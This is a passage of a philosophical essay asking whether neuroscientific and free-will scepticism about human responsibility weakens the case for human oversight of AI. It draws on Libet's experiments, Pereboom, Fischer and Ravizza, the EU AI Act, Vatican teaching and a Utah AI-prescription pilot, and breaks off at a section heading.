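# Whether neuroscientific challenges to human responsibility weaken arguments for human oversight of AI

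## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people can watch, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Lawmakers and regulators ask for it in fields such as medicine, hiring and policing. One common reason is that when an important decision goes wrong, people want to find someone responsible for it, and a machine does not seem to qualify. Since the 1980s, though, some neuroscientists and philosophers have used brain experiments to argue that people do not control their actions in the way responsibility requires. If they are right, the person overseeing an AI system may not qualify as responsible either.

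In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported an experiment in which people moved a hand whenever they chose. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas, began on average about half a second before the movement, but people dated their first awareness of the urge to move to only about a fifth of a second before it. In other studies, surgeons applied current to the exposed brains of awake patients and reported that stimulating some sites made patients feel an urge to move, while stimulating others made them move without noticing.

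Put as an argument, the challenge to oversight is short:

1. Brain science shows that people lack the control over their actions that responsibility requires.
2. A main reason for human oversight of AI is that it keeps a responsible person behind each important decision.
3. So that reason for human oversight fails.

Nothing in it is special to AI. If it works, it works equally well against having a judge sign a search warrant.

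A critic can dispute the argument at several points. The recordings may not show that the brain settles a decision before the person is aware of deciding. Even if they do, inferring a lack of control takes a further premise about what responsibility requires, and philosophers disagree about that premise. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on being able to recognise reasons and act on them will question whether the timing of a hand movement is relevant. The word "responsible" must also mean the same thing in both premises. If the experiments threaten one kind of responsibility and oversight depends on another, the conclusion does not follow. Even if it does follow, it removes one reason for oversight without affecting any others.

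### What overseers do

Oversight takes several forms, which differ greatly in what a person has to do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. People can also let the system run and check all or a sample of its decisions afterwards. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, class all of these as reactive, because the person responds to something the system has done or is about to do. They contrast this with anticipatory oversight, in which people decide before the system starts work what its rules and limits are and when it must call in a human.

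Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she has to approve every reply, she loses the time she hoped to save. If she checks only the general pattern, she will miss things that matter in a single message, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. So she has to say in advance what the AI may do and when it must ask her, and revise those instructions as she inspects the results.

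A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 uses most of these forms in turn. Nolla Health, a New York company, runs an app in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles, and receives a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate. The app offers only topical treatments and does not treat severe acne.

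Physician review decreases as the pilot progresses. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician reviews and approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. In the second stage, which extends to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The company's description, quoted by ABC News, gives the same order of approval, later review and spot checks, but differs in the details. In that version, two physicians independently approve each early prescription, second-stage reviews take place at least weekly, and the later sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

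To move from one stage to the next, the company must reach 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, record no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The program also has anticipatory oversight. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the AI can only select from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. Practicing physicians and dermatologists reviewed the program's design before the state authorized it.

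With a 10% sample, physicians never see about nine in ten prescriptions unless something goes wrong. The phrase "a responsible person behind each decision" therefore describes the first 100 patients quite literally and later patients much less so. For a prescription late in the pilot, people chose the permitted treatments, set the sampling rate and agreed to the arrangement, but nobody may have considered that particular patient.

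### What oversight is for

People who defend human oversight give at least six reasons for it:

- If a decision does harm, there is a person who deserves the blame.
- Those affected can ask a person why the decision went as it did, and can expect a justification.
- People who expect to bear the consequences of a mistake have an incentive to take care, and so do the organisations that employ them.
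- A person who looks at the system's output will catch some of its errors.
- Some decisions, such as a prison sentence, are legitimate only if someone with the proper authority makes them.
- Respect for people whose health, money or liberty is at stake requires that another human being give their case some thought.

These reasons can support different policies, as the Utah schedule shows. Relaxing the checks as the AI's agreement with the physicians rises makes sense if the checks are meant to catch errors, since there are fewer to catch. It makes much less sense if they are meant to provide someone to blame for each bad prescription. A more accurate AI makes fewer bad prescriptions, but each one still needs a culpable person.

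The reasons also differ in how much human agency they require. Catching errors takes knowledge, attention and the power to act. An incentive works on anyone who can foresee a penalty and adjust. Neither obviously requires that the overseer deserve anything. The neuroscientific challenge applies most clearly to blame. Whether it also affects the reasons about answering, legitimacy and respect depends on what a person has to be like to answer for a decision or to hold authority over one.

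Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets more specific requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that employers use to select staff or lenders use to score borrowers. Baum and colleagues describe the article as introducing oversight as a central safeguard for such systems. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

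The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

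None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit. The rules start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires only that overseers have certain abilities and powers. It does not mention blame or include any position on free will. To challenge it directly, a neuroscientist would have to show that people cannot understand a system, doubt its output or press the stop button for a good reason. That is a much stronger claim than any about when people become conscious of an urge to move a hand.

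### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose a cream prescribed by the Utah AI burns a patient's face. The question "Who is responsible?" has several answers because it has several meanings.

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish causal from moral responsibility with the case of a scientist handling a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because her stumble was part of what led to the deaths, but it would be odd to condemn her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and others would be right to respond to her with disapproval or punishment. Causal responsibility doesn't require a mind, so the fly is also partly responsible in this sense, as is the AI that picked the cream.

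Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The scientist ought to check her tubes for cracks whether or not one ever breaks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its service, and the reviewing physicians have duties of their own. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that someone who neglects such a duty becomes a candidate for blame. But the duty exists before any harm occurs, and a person can carry it out well or badly regardless of what is true about desert.

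Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty under the law. The agreement forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's outputs, and an injured patient keeps any legal remedy that the agreement does not expressly waive. A company can be liable even though it has no brain in which to measure a readiness potential, so facts about conscious intention are often irrelevant, at least to this sense of responsibility.

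Answerability is closer to what people usually mean by moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) takes the idea from the philosophers Thomas Scanlon and Hilary Bok. A person is answerable for an action if it is connected to her capacity to judge and evaluate in a way that entitles others, in principle, to ask her to justify it. For example, it is fair to ask a physician why she approved a cream. If her reasons are poor, the patient may reasonably want an apology or some assurance that she will do better.

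Baum and colleagues defend a form of answerability that could cover a physician who never saw the prescription. Under what they call strict moral answerability, people who set an AI system's limits in advance owe an explanation when it does harm, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the people who fixed the permitted treatments would have to answer to the burned patient, however careful they had been. This extends answerability to the later stages of the pilot, but it also makes having to answer depend less on having done something wrong.

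The last sense, basic desert, is at the centre of the philosophical dispute. Derk Pereboom, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, says that an agent is responsible in this sense if she would deserve blame or praise just because she performed the action, given that she understood its moral status. "Basic" means that what she deserves doesn't depend on any good the blame might do. One way to test for basic desert is to imagine an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments after everyone has died, when punishment can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If it would still be right for the judge to treat a murderer worse than a nurse, that can only be because of what they deserve.

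Forward-looking responsibility means holding people to account to protect others, repair relationships and reform behaviour, without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer. Lauwaert and Oimann say that it can be right to punish a morally responsible person, but this could be because the person deserves it or because punishment will prevent the next accident. The term "responsibility gap" is ambiguous in the same way. It refers to a case in which an AI system causes harm and no one properly bears responsibility for it.

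People who say that science has refuted responsibility usually mean basic desert, while people who want a responsible person behind an AI's decision might mean any of the five senses of responsibility, or several that they haven't distinguished. To make the numbered argument valid, its defender therefore has to show either that oversight depends on basic desert or that the brain evidence also takes away answerability and the capacity to perform a role.

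### Positions on free will

Many philosophers define free will as the control over action that moral responsibility requires, so views about one tend to come with views about the other.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. Physicists have not settled whether it is true. The usual interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the philosopher Ted Honderich argues that choices and ordinary brain activity would probably still be determined even if particles behave randomly.

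Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists explain the control this requires in terms of abilities a determined creature could have, such as the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Libertarianism, which here is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, is the view that people have free will and that free will requires choices that earlier causes do not determine.

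Responsibility scepticism is the view that no one is ever responsible in the sense of basic desert. It is distinct from determinism, although older sceptics based their case on determinism. Most current sceptics argue instead that what people are and do ultimately results from factors beyond their control, whether those factors are deterministic causes, chance or luck. Pereboom's version, hard incompatibilism, says that people lack the free will needed for basic desert whether or not determinism is true. These sceptics would therefore keep their view even if Libet's recordings proved to be an artefact.

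The experiments raise a worry that is separate from determinism. In a deterministic world, a physician's conscious thoughts about a patient could still help cause her decision to refuse a prescription, even though those thoughts would have causes of their own. On the more alarming reading of Libet, conscious thought comes too late to be a cause at all, so the physician's deliberation accompanies her decision without affecting it. A compatibilist can accept determinism but has to take this reading of Libet seriously. Both are problems for a libertarian, who holds that the physician's decision is free only if nothing beforehand had already settled it.

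## The view that oversight rests on uncaused human choice

Libertarians about free will can give the most direct explanation of why a human must be responsible for a machine's decisions. On their view, a person deserves blame for an act only if she is its ultimate source, meaning that nothing outside her control was enough to cause it. A machine's behaviour follows from its design, training and inputs, none of which it chose. Someone can therefore deserve blame for a bad decision only if a human involved could have changed it, and human oversight provides such a person.

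This would explain why a better machine can't replace the overseer, since greater accuracy doesn't make a system the source of its own behaviour.

The idea of an ultimate source also has some appeal outside debates about AI. When people learn that a drug caused someone's violent outburst, they tend to blame her less, because the outburst seems to have come from the drug. Libertarians extend this reasoning to all her actions, arguing that if causes from before her birth were enough to produce everything she does, none of it comes from her in the way blame requires.

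### Two accounts of the human source

"Uncaused" only loosely describes the choices that most libertarians have in mind. A few philosophers, such as Carl Ginet, hold that a free choice has no cause, but the two best-known libertarian accounts allow for causes.

Suppose a physician refuses to approve a dangerous prescription, and her conscientious character made any other decision impossible. Robert Kane, whose fullest account is *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), says that she can still deserve praise if she is responsible for her character, as she would be if her own earlier choices formed it. But if her character at that time determined those choices, she must also be responsible for that earlier character. This regress must end, because her life had a beginning. Kane concludes that, for her to be responsible, some of her choices must have had no sufficient cause. He calls these self-forming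 actions.

In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone attacking a stranger in an alley. Her conscience pulls her towards stopping and her ambition towards walking on. Kane suggests that this conflict makes her brain so sensitive that tiny undetermined events can affect the outcome. She is trying to do both things at once, and whichever effort succeeds, she acts for reasons she already had. Those reasons affect how probable each choice is but don't determine which one she makes.

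Agent-causal theorists think that this leaves too much to events. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor more recently, argued that the person herself causes a free decision, and that her causing it is something more than any event in her brain or mind. Her reasons incline her, but she settles the matter, and nothing makes her settle it as she does. Critics find it mysterious how a person could cause anything except through events that take place in her. But the account does provide the kind of cause that the argument about machines needs, one that a person can be and a program perhaps can't.

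On Kane's account, a physician who approves her fortieth sensible acne prescription of the day is not performing a self-forming action, because she is not torn about it. Any responsibility she has for the approval comes from earlier choices that made her careful or careless. The libertarian therefore doesn't need to claim that each approval is undetermined, only that some of those earlier choices were.

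It is also not certain that only humans can have such a history. Engineers could build a learning system in which truly random events settle conflicts between its goals. A libertarian can reply that the system would have no efforts or reasons of its own, only processes that people describe in those terms. That may well be right, but then the machine is disqualified because it has no mind, and that would disqualify it even if human choices turned out to be determined.

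### Who argues this way about AI

Few writers on AI set out the whole argument, though parts of it are common. In Patheos' *AI and Agency*, a teacher describes students who were convinced that AI cannot choose freely in the way people believe humans do. The teacher infers that if responsibility requires free choice, AI can't be responsible for what it does. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, reports that some philosophers consider control or choice the core ability for moral responsibility.

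In *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan contrasts machine autonomy with human autonomy, which he calls a basis for acting as free moral agents and connects with Immanuel Kant's view of free will. Yet he also argues from neuroscience that people are emotional, amoral and egoistic by nature, with a strong inborn drive to survive, and that circumstances largely shape their moral compass. Such people are not obviously the ultimate source of their choices. Al-Rodhan's case against autonomous weapons seems to depend less on free will than on compassion, conscience and the need for accountability, which he discusses at greater length.

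*The New Gospel According to A.I* (2021), a bulletin from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, raises a difficulty for this view. One can argue that a machine is always driven by goals that humans set, but also that outside factors such as genes ultimately motivate everything humans do.

The remark that sounds most libertarian comes from *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (2024), by the philosopher David Danks and the computing professor Mike Kirby. They imagine a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. In many such cases the designers could not have predicted exactly what the taxi would do, so blaming them is unattractive. Blaming the taxi is unattractive too, because its code and sensor data dictate its behaviour, and it "seems odd to morally judge a machine that had no choice."

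Read alone, that sentence implies that determinism removes responsibility, but in the next paragraph of the full article, which the National Catholic Reporter reprinted, the two professors write that many modern philosophers think rational agents can be responsible even for actions completely predetermined by neuroscience or code. They object to holding the taxi responsible because it almost certainly lacks certain capabilities, such as the ability to shape its own values, and a compatibilist could make the same objection.

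Danks and Kirby then turn to medieval theologians, who asked how people could be responsible if an all-knowing God had designed them. According to Danks and Kirby, the theologians held that the intellect works out the options and the will freely picks one. For example, on a rainy day a person's intellect concludes that she should take an umbrella, and her will picks the red one over the blue. If her intellect leaves her only one option, she could not have done otherwise and is not responsible.

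Danks and Kirby say a developer supplies an AI's "intellect". In their view, the developer is responsible for a self-driving taxi's accident at a crosswalk if the developer wrote explicit rules for crosswalks. If the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something the developer didn't intend, the taxi's "will" made the selection and the taxi is responsible.

So they end up holding a machine responsible, which the libertarian argument for oversight was supposed to rule out. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their starting point. If code and data determine the taxi's behaviour, they do so at the oddly painted crosswalk as much as at the ordinary one. The cases differ in how much the developer could foresee, but behaviour that is hard to foresee can still be determined.

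### What the Vatican has asserted

The full argument is more likely to appear in Catholic teaching. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines freedom as an ability, grounded in reason and the will, "to act or not to act", and says this freedom makes praise and blame appropriate. It also describes the human being as able to initiate and control his actions and as "master over his acts".

This seems to describe people as the ultimate sources of their choices, but the Church has left some room for interpretation. Around 1600, Dominican and Jesuit theologians argued for years about whether God's action on the will fixes what a person freely chooses. Pope Paul V ended the dispute in 1607 without ruling for either side. But neither side thought that natural causes fix human choices, so the Church probably rejects the kind of determinism at issue here. That does not settle whether it relies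 on this rejection when it argues for human control of AI.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, comes closest to this view in its account of the soul. It says that free will belongs to the soul, through which a person transcends the material world, and a footnote adds that human thought "eludes programming and transcends constraints". The note also makes a version of the claim that machines are not sources of their actions, stating that even when AI systems follow paths nobody can reconstruct, they ultimately pursue goals that humans assigned to them.

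The Vatican gives a longer list, though, when it explains why only the human is a moral agent. A human exercises freedom in deciding, accepts the consequences, has the self-awareness to listen to conscience, and discerns with prudence what good is possible in a situation. The Vatican concludes from this that ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI should rest with human decision-makers, with accountability at each stage. Someone who thought that upbringing and brain chemistry determine a person's judgments of conscience could accept nearly all of that.

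On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told a meeting of AI scientists and other experts that the future of AI is not predetermined. He meant that it depends on human choices, so people have a duty to guide AI's applications, change them and sometimes refuse them. He was not taking a position on physics. A determinist can accept his point, because in a determined world the future of AI would still depend on what people choose, even though their choices would have causes too. Determinism is different from fatalism, the view that the future will be the same no matter what anyone chooses.

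Leo XIV quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, to explain why machines are tools and not persons. He had written that AI has no experiences and no body, feels neither joy nor pain, does not mature through relationships, and does not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. These claims are about inner life and don't mention undetermined choice. He added that granting AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to confront a faceless entity.

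He also said that some decisions must never be delegated. Decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", according to the English text in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Too little time or knowledge can keep an overseer from being effective or informed, whatever the truth about free will. The Vatican probably does believe that people make choices that nature does not determine, but most of its case for oversight would hold without that belief.

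### From a programmed robot to an ordinary person

If programming excuses a machine, it may also excuse people. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) gives a manipulation argument that determinism rules out deserved blame. His version starts with a human, but for a question about AI it helps to start one step earlier, with a machine.

In one thought experiment, a robot kills a man called White. Its programmers gave it goals and rules which, together with that day's sensor data, made the killing inevitable. Most people would blame the programmers. A compatibilist would agree, but would add that the robot is also excused because it can't understand moral reasons.

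Pereboom's first case removes that excuse. Plum is a human being who kills White out of self-interest. Just before he starts to think about what to do, neuroscientists use a radio-like technology to make his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to decide to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise. Still, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for moral responsibility. He wants to kill White and is content to have that desire, which is not irresistible. He often reasons selfishly, so the decision is in character, though he sometimes lets moral reasons restrain him. Given different reasons, the same kind of deliberation would have led him to spare White. Pereboom thinks Plum doesn't deserve blame but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree.

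The later cases, which Pereboom develops in his books, make Plum's situation gradually more normal. In the next one, instead of pressing a button, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason as he does, which leads to the same decision. In the case after that, a strict upbringing in his family and community replaces the neuroscientists and gives Plum the same habits of thought when he is too young to resist. In the last case, nobody manipulates Plum and he grows up in ordinary circumstances, but determinism is true, so earlier causes fix his decision to kill White.

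Pereboom challenges the compatibilist to find a relevant difference between any two neighbouring cases that would make Plum blameless in one and blameworthy in the next. The obvious candidate is that other agents control Plum in the early cases, but it is unclear why that should affect what he deserves if his own control over the decision is the same throughout. Without such a difference, the excuse that applies in the button case also applies under ordinary determinism. It would excuse a physician who carelessly approved a harmful cream, just as it excuses the robot.

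The argument also shows what is wrong with the phrase "had no choice", which would apply to every human being in a determined world as much as to the taxi. Pereboom grants that Plum has a general ability to refrain from killing, but asks whether Plum could have exercised it on this occasion, and expects many people to answer no. The taxi, too, has a general ability to brake for pedestrians. It had no choice in the sense that, given its code and sensor data, it could not have exercised that ability when it hit one.

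Compatibilists either insist that Plum is blameworthy even in the first case or look for a relevant difference between the cases. Libertarians accept that Plum would be blameless in every case, but reply that ordinary people are not in his position even in the last case, because the past does not fix all of their choices. This reply is consistent, but it makes the defence of oversight depend on a question that physicists have not settled. If human choices turned out to be determined, then on this view the physician would deserve no more blame than the taxi, and involving her in the decision would not supply anyone to blame.

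### Luck

Many philosophers doubt that undetermined choices would help even if people make them. Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian, asks what would happen if God repeatedly returned the universe to the moment just before such a choice. Suppose God does this a thousand times with Kane's businesswoman, and she stops to help in 600 of the replays and walks on in the other 400. Everything about her is the same each time until she chooses, so her character, her reasons and the strength of her efforts can't explain why she stopped in one replay and walked on in another. The difference seems to be luck, which is a poor basis for blame.

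Kane answers with the example of an angry man who tries to break a glass tabletop by bringing his arm down on it. Because of undetermined activity in his nerves, the blow may or may not be hard enough. If the glass breaks, he can hardly excuse himself by saying it might not have, since he was trying to break it. According to Kane, the businesswoman is trying to do two things at once, so whichever she does, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do.

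But the angry man had already made up his mind, and chance affected only whether he succeeded, whereas the businesswoman is still undecided and chance affects which of her efforts wins. An agent-causal theorist would say that she settles this herself. In the replays, though, the same person, with the same causal power and reasons, sometimes settles it one way and sometimes the other. O'Connor and others reply that her conscience can explain why she stopped without explaining why she stopped instead of walking on.

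These answers make it plausible that an undetermined choice can still be the agent's own. They are less successful in showing that she has more control over it than a person would have if the same choice were determined. The libertarian argument for oversight needs this extra control to distinguish the physician from the taxi.

### What brain science could show

Kane's account also requires undetermined events to occur in the brain at the right moments. Neuroscientists have found a lot of noise there. The channels that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane open and close irregularly. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it often fails to release any transmitter. A neuron may fire differently when the same stimulus is repeated.

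But noise, in this sense, is variation that researchers can't predict from what they have measured. A coin toss is noisy too, and ordinary mechanics may well determine how the coin lands. To test determinism directly, researchers would have to put a brain into exactly the same state twice and see whether it did the same thing, which no one can do. A scanner that predicted people's choices nine times out of ten wouldn't prove determinism either, since Kane allows a free choice to be highly probable in advance.

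Even if physicists established that atomic events involve real chance, and neuroscientists traced some of it to the firing of particular neurons, the effect might average out over the many neurons that contribute to a decision. If it didn't, it would still have to occur during the kind of conflict that Kane describes, and the outcome would have to be something the person did for her own reasons. An electrode could help show when the effect occurred, but whether the outcome counts as the person's own doing is a philosophical question.

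One could connect a taxi's steering software to a Geiger counter, so that radioactive decay sometimes controlled which way the taxi swerved. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, the taxi's behaviour would then be undetermined, but blaming the taxi would be no fairer than before. Al-Rodhan cites a similar point by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that randomness alone is not a ground for claiming autonomy.

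### Which reasons for oversight need undetermined choice

If earlier causes fix everything an overseer does, that clearly weakens one of the six reasons for oversight, the one about deserved blame, at least if libertarians about free will are right about what it takes to deserve blame.

The argument that human oversight catches errors does not depend on undetermined choice. A patient wants a physician who would reject a harmful cream every time if the same situation were replayed a thousand times, and a physician whose refusal depended on chance would be a worse safeguard. Incentives do not require undetermined choice either. The threat of losing a licence works only if it helps cause a physician's decisions.

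Being able to ask a person for a justification is a harder case. A physician whose choices are causally determined can still say what she considered and admit that her reasons were poor. But the patient may also want her to apologise, and some people would understand an apology as conceding that she could have done otherwise on that very occasion. If so, that part of what the patient wants depends on libertarian freedom, although an explanation and a sincere commitment to do better do not.

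A judge's authority comes from an appointment and from the law that set up the court, and neither includes a finding about whether the judge has free will. A prison sentence meant to give an offender what he deserves may well presuppose that the offender has free will, but that is equally true if a machine passes the sentence.

On respect, Leo XIV warned that a person whose name goes on a list of suspects or into a border-control database may be reduced to a piece of data. Such a person lacks the attention of someone who understands what it is like to lose one's liberty. Giving that attention takes experience and some sympathy. A believer may hold that only a being with a free soul can have these, but that is a further claim about what minds are made of.

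Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to the subject of free choice where it requires that an overseer be able to decide not to use a system or to disregard its output. Compatibilists and libertarians disagree about what it takes to be able to decide in the sense needed to deserve praise or blame. But the article is meant to reduce risks, and an overseer who would reject the output whenever she saw good evidence against it serves that purpose, even if the evidence determines her response.

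The language of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons is more explicitly moral. In his October address, Leo XIV urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The talks have gone on for more than a decade, and a group of government experts has been working on a text. States disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding.

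The experts can draw on earlier texts from the same process. Under guiding principles that the states adopted in 2019, humans should remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Drafts from 2024 and 2025 refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A libertarian can read the 2019 principle as saying that machines are not the ultimate sources of their actions. But a delegate could also support it because a machine can't explain an attack to investigators, pay compensation or serve a sentence. States with very different religions and legal traditions accepted the principle without having to agree on which reason was right. A court can likewise try a commander for ordering an unlawful attack without deciding whether earlier causes made the order inevitable.

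## The compatibilist view that oversight needs responsiveness to reasons

A court can try a commander without settling whether determinism is true, but it has to ask whether he knew what he was ordering, whether anyone forced him, and whether he was in his right mind. Compatibilists think questions like these are enough to decide whether someone is responsible. On their view, the overseer of an AI system must be someone who would act differently if she had good reason to, and it doesn't matter that her response has causes.

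Writers on AI mostly rely on the version of compatibilism that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer explains its appeal by imagining that physicists had believed the laws of nature make events 99% probable, and then found that the figure is 100%. He doesn't think this discovery should lead anyone to stop treating people as responsible. He admits that the example only shows what a good theory of responsibility would look like and is no evidence that such a theory is true.

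### Control without the ability to do otherwise

Fischer compares two drivers who turn right. The first has a working car and could have turned left. The second has faulty steering and doesn't know it. His car would go right even if he tried to steer it elsewhere. Since he only tries to turn right, the fault makes no difference, and he steers the car just as the first driver does. Fischer says both drivers have guidance control, because each actually guides the car, but only the first has regulative control, the power to make the car go somewhere else.

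The second driver could still have tried to turn left, so he had some alternatives. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases that remove even these. In a Frankfurt case about oversight, a physician might be reviewing an AI's prescriptions, including one for a cream that will burn the patient. Someone who profits from the cream has secretly put a device in her brain. If she shows any inclination to reject the prescription, the device will make her approve it. But the device never has to act, because she is in a hurry and approves the cream without reading the patient's answers.

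Most people would blame her, even though she could not have done anything else. The device played no part in how she came to approve the cream. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

Libertarians such as Robert Kane and David Widerker ask how the device could predict her decision in time to intervene. If an earlier sign in her brain reliably predicts her decision, the case seems to assume that the decision is already determined, and a libertarian will deny that she is to blame. If no sign is reliable, she can begin to decide against the cream before the device reacts, so she has an alternative. Fischer replies that this alternative is only a "flicker of freedom". A stray inclination that sets off the device is not something she does on purpose, and it is hard to see how the mere possibility of it could make her blameworthy.

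Fischer's reply is plausible, but it doesn't establish compatibilism. Determinism could still rule out responsibility by putting the ultimate source of an act outside the person, as the manipulation argument suggests. Fischer accepts that this is a separate challenge, but he has examined several reasons for thinking that determinism rules out responsibility directly and finds none convincing.

### Guidance control

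An agent has guidance control over an act when the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way the act came about, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or stimulation by an electrode.

The test for responsiveness keeps the actual mechanism the same and changes the reasons. In the Frankfurt case, the physician's ordinary thinking produced the approval, so the test leaves the device out. If she would have rejected the cream after noticing an allergy warning, her thinking was responsive to reasons, even though she could not in fact have rejected it with the device in place.

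"Moderately" means that the theory sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The agent must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, and some of them must be moral reasons. She needs to act on good reasons in only some of the situations where she recognises them. If the theory required her to act on them every time, it would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong, since they recognise a good reason and don't act on it.

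The second demand may be too weak. Fischer and Ravizza claimed that a mechanism able to react to one good reason can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run outside if his house caught fire. The man reacts to one reason, but it seems harsh to say that he could control whether he went to the wedding. Fischer acknowledges that many philosophers find his and Ravizza's claim unconvincing and says he could drop it without giving up his main conclusions. A physician who would reject an AI's prescription only if it were for bleach also reacts to one reason, but an oversight scheme that counted her as in control would require too little of her.

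The ownership condition is meant to exclude people whose reasoning someone else has secretly taken over, since hypnosis or brain stimulation could produce a mechanism that responds to reasons quite well. According to Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to believe, based on evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects.

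Fischer leaves open whether being responsible means being a fair target of resentment and gratitude, being open to moral judgment, or owing others an explanation (answerability). He thinks guidance control is the right condition in each case. Someone who doubts that guidance control is enough for basic desert could therefore still accept it as the condition for answerability.

### From a person's control to control over a machine

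Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 without saying precisely what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defined it in terms of guidance control. Because people act through machines, the paper treats the machine as part of the mechanism that leads from a person's reasons to an effect in the world, and applies conditions like Fischer and Ravizza's to the whole mechanism.

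They don't take a side on free will in general, but they explain why compatibilism suits their purpose. If responsibility came from a special human power to escape causal influences, handing any decision to a machine might seem to remove responsibility. If nobody is ever responsible, there is no responsibility to preserve. A compatibilist can instead ask which ways of handing over decisions keep the right kind of control.

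Having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead propose two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition corresponds to reasons-responsiveness. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a weapon aimed at a building that an officer believes contains only soldiers must respond differently if children are there. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires that a person would not have held a belief if it had been false.

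A system can give the right answers without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition corresponds to ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to see that others may fairly blame her for those effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

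A single person has to both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no one meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is a responsibility gap.

Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it because the weapon does what she wants and she understands what it will do, which is also why she is guilty.

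### The two conditions in the Utah pilot

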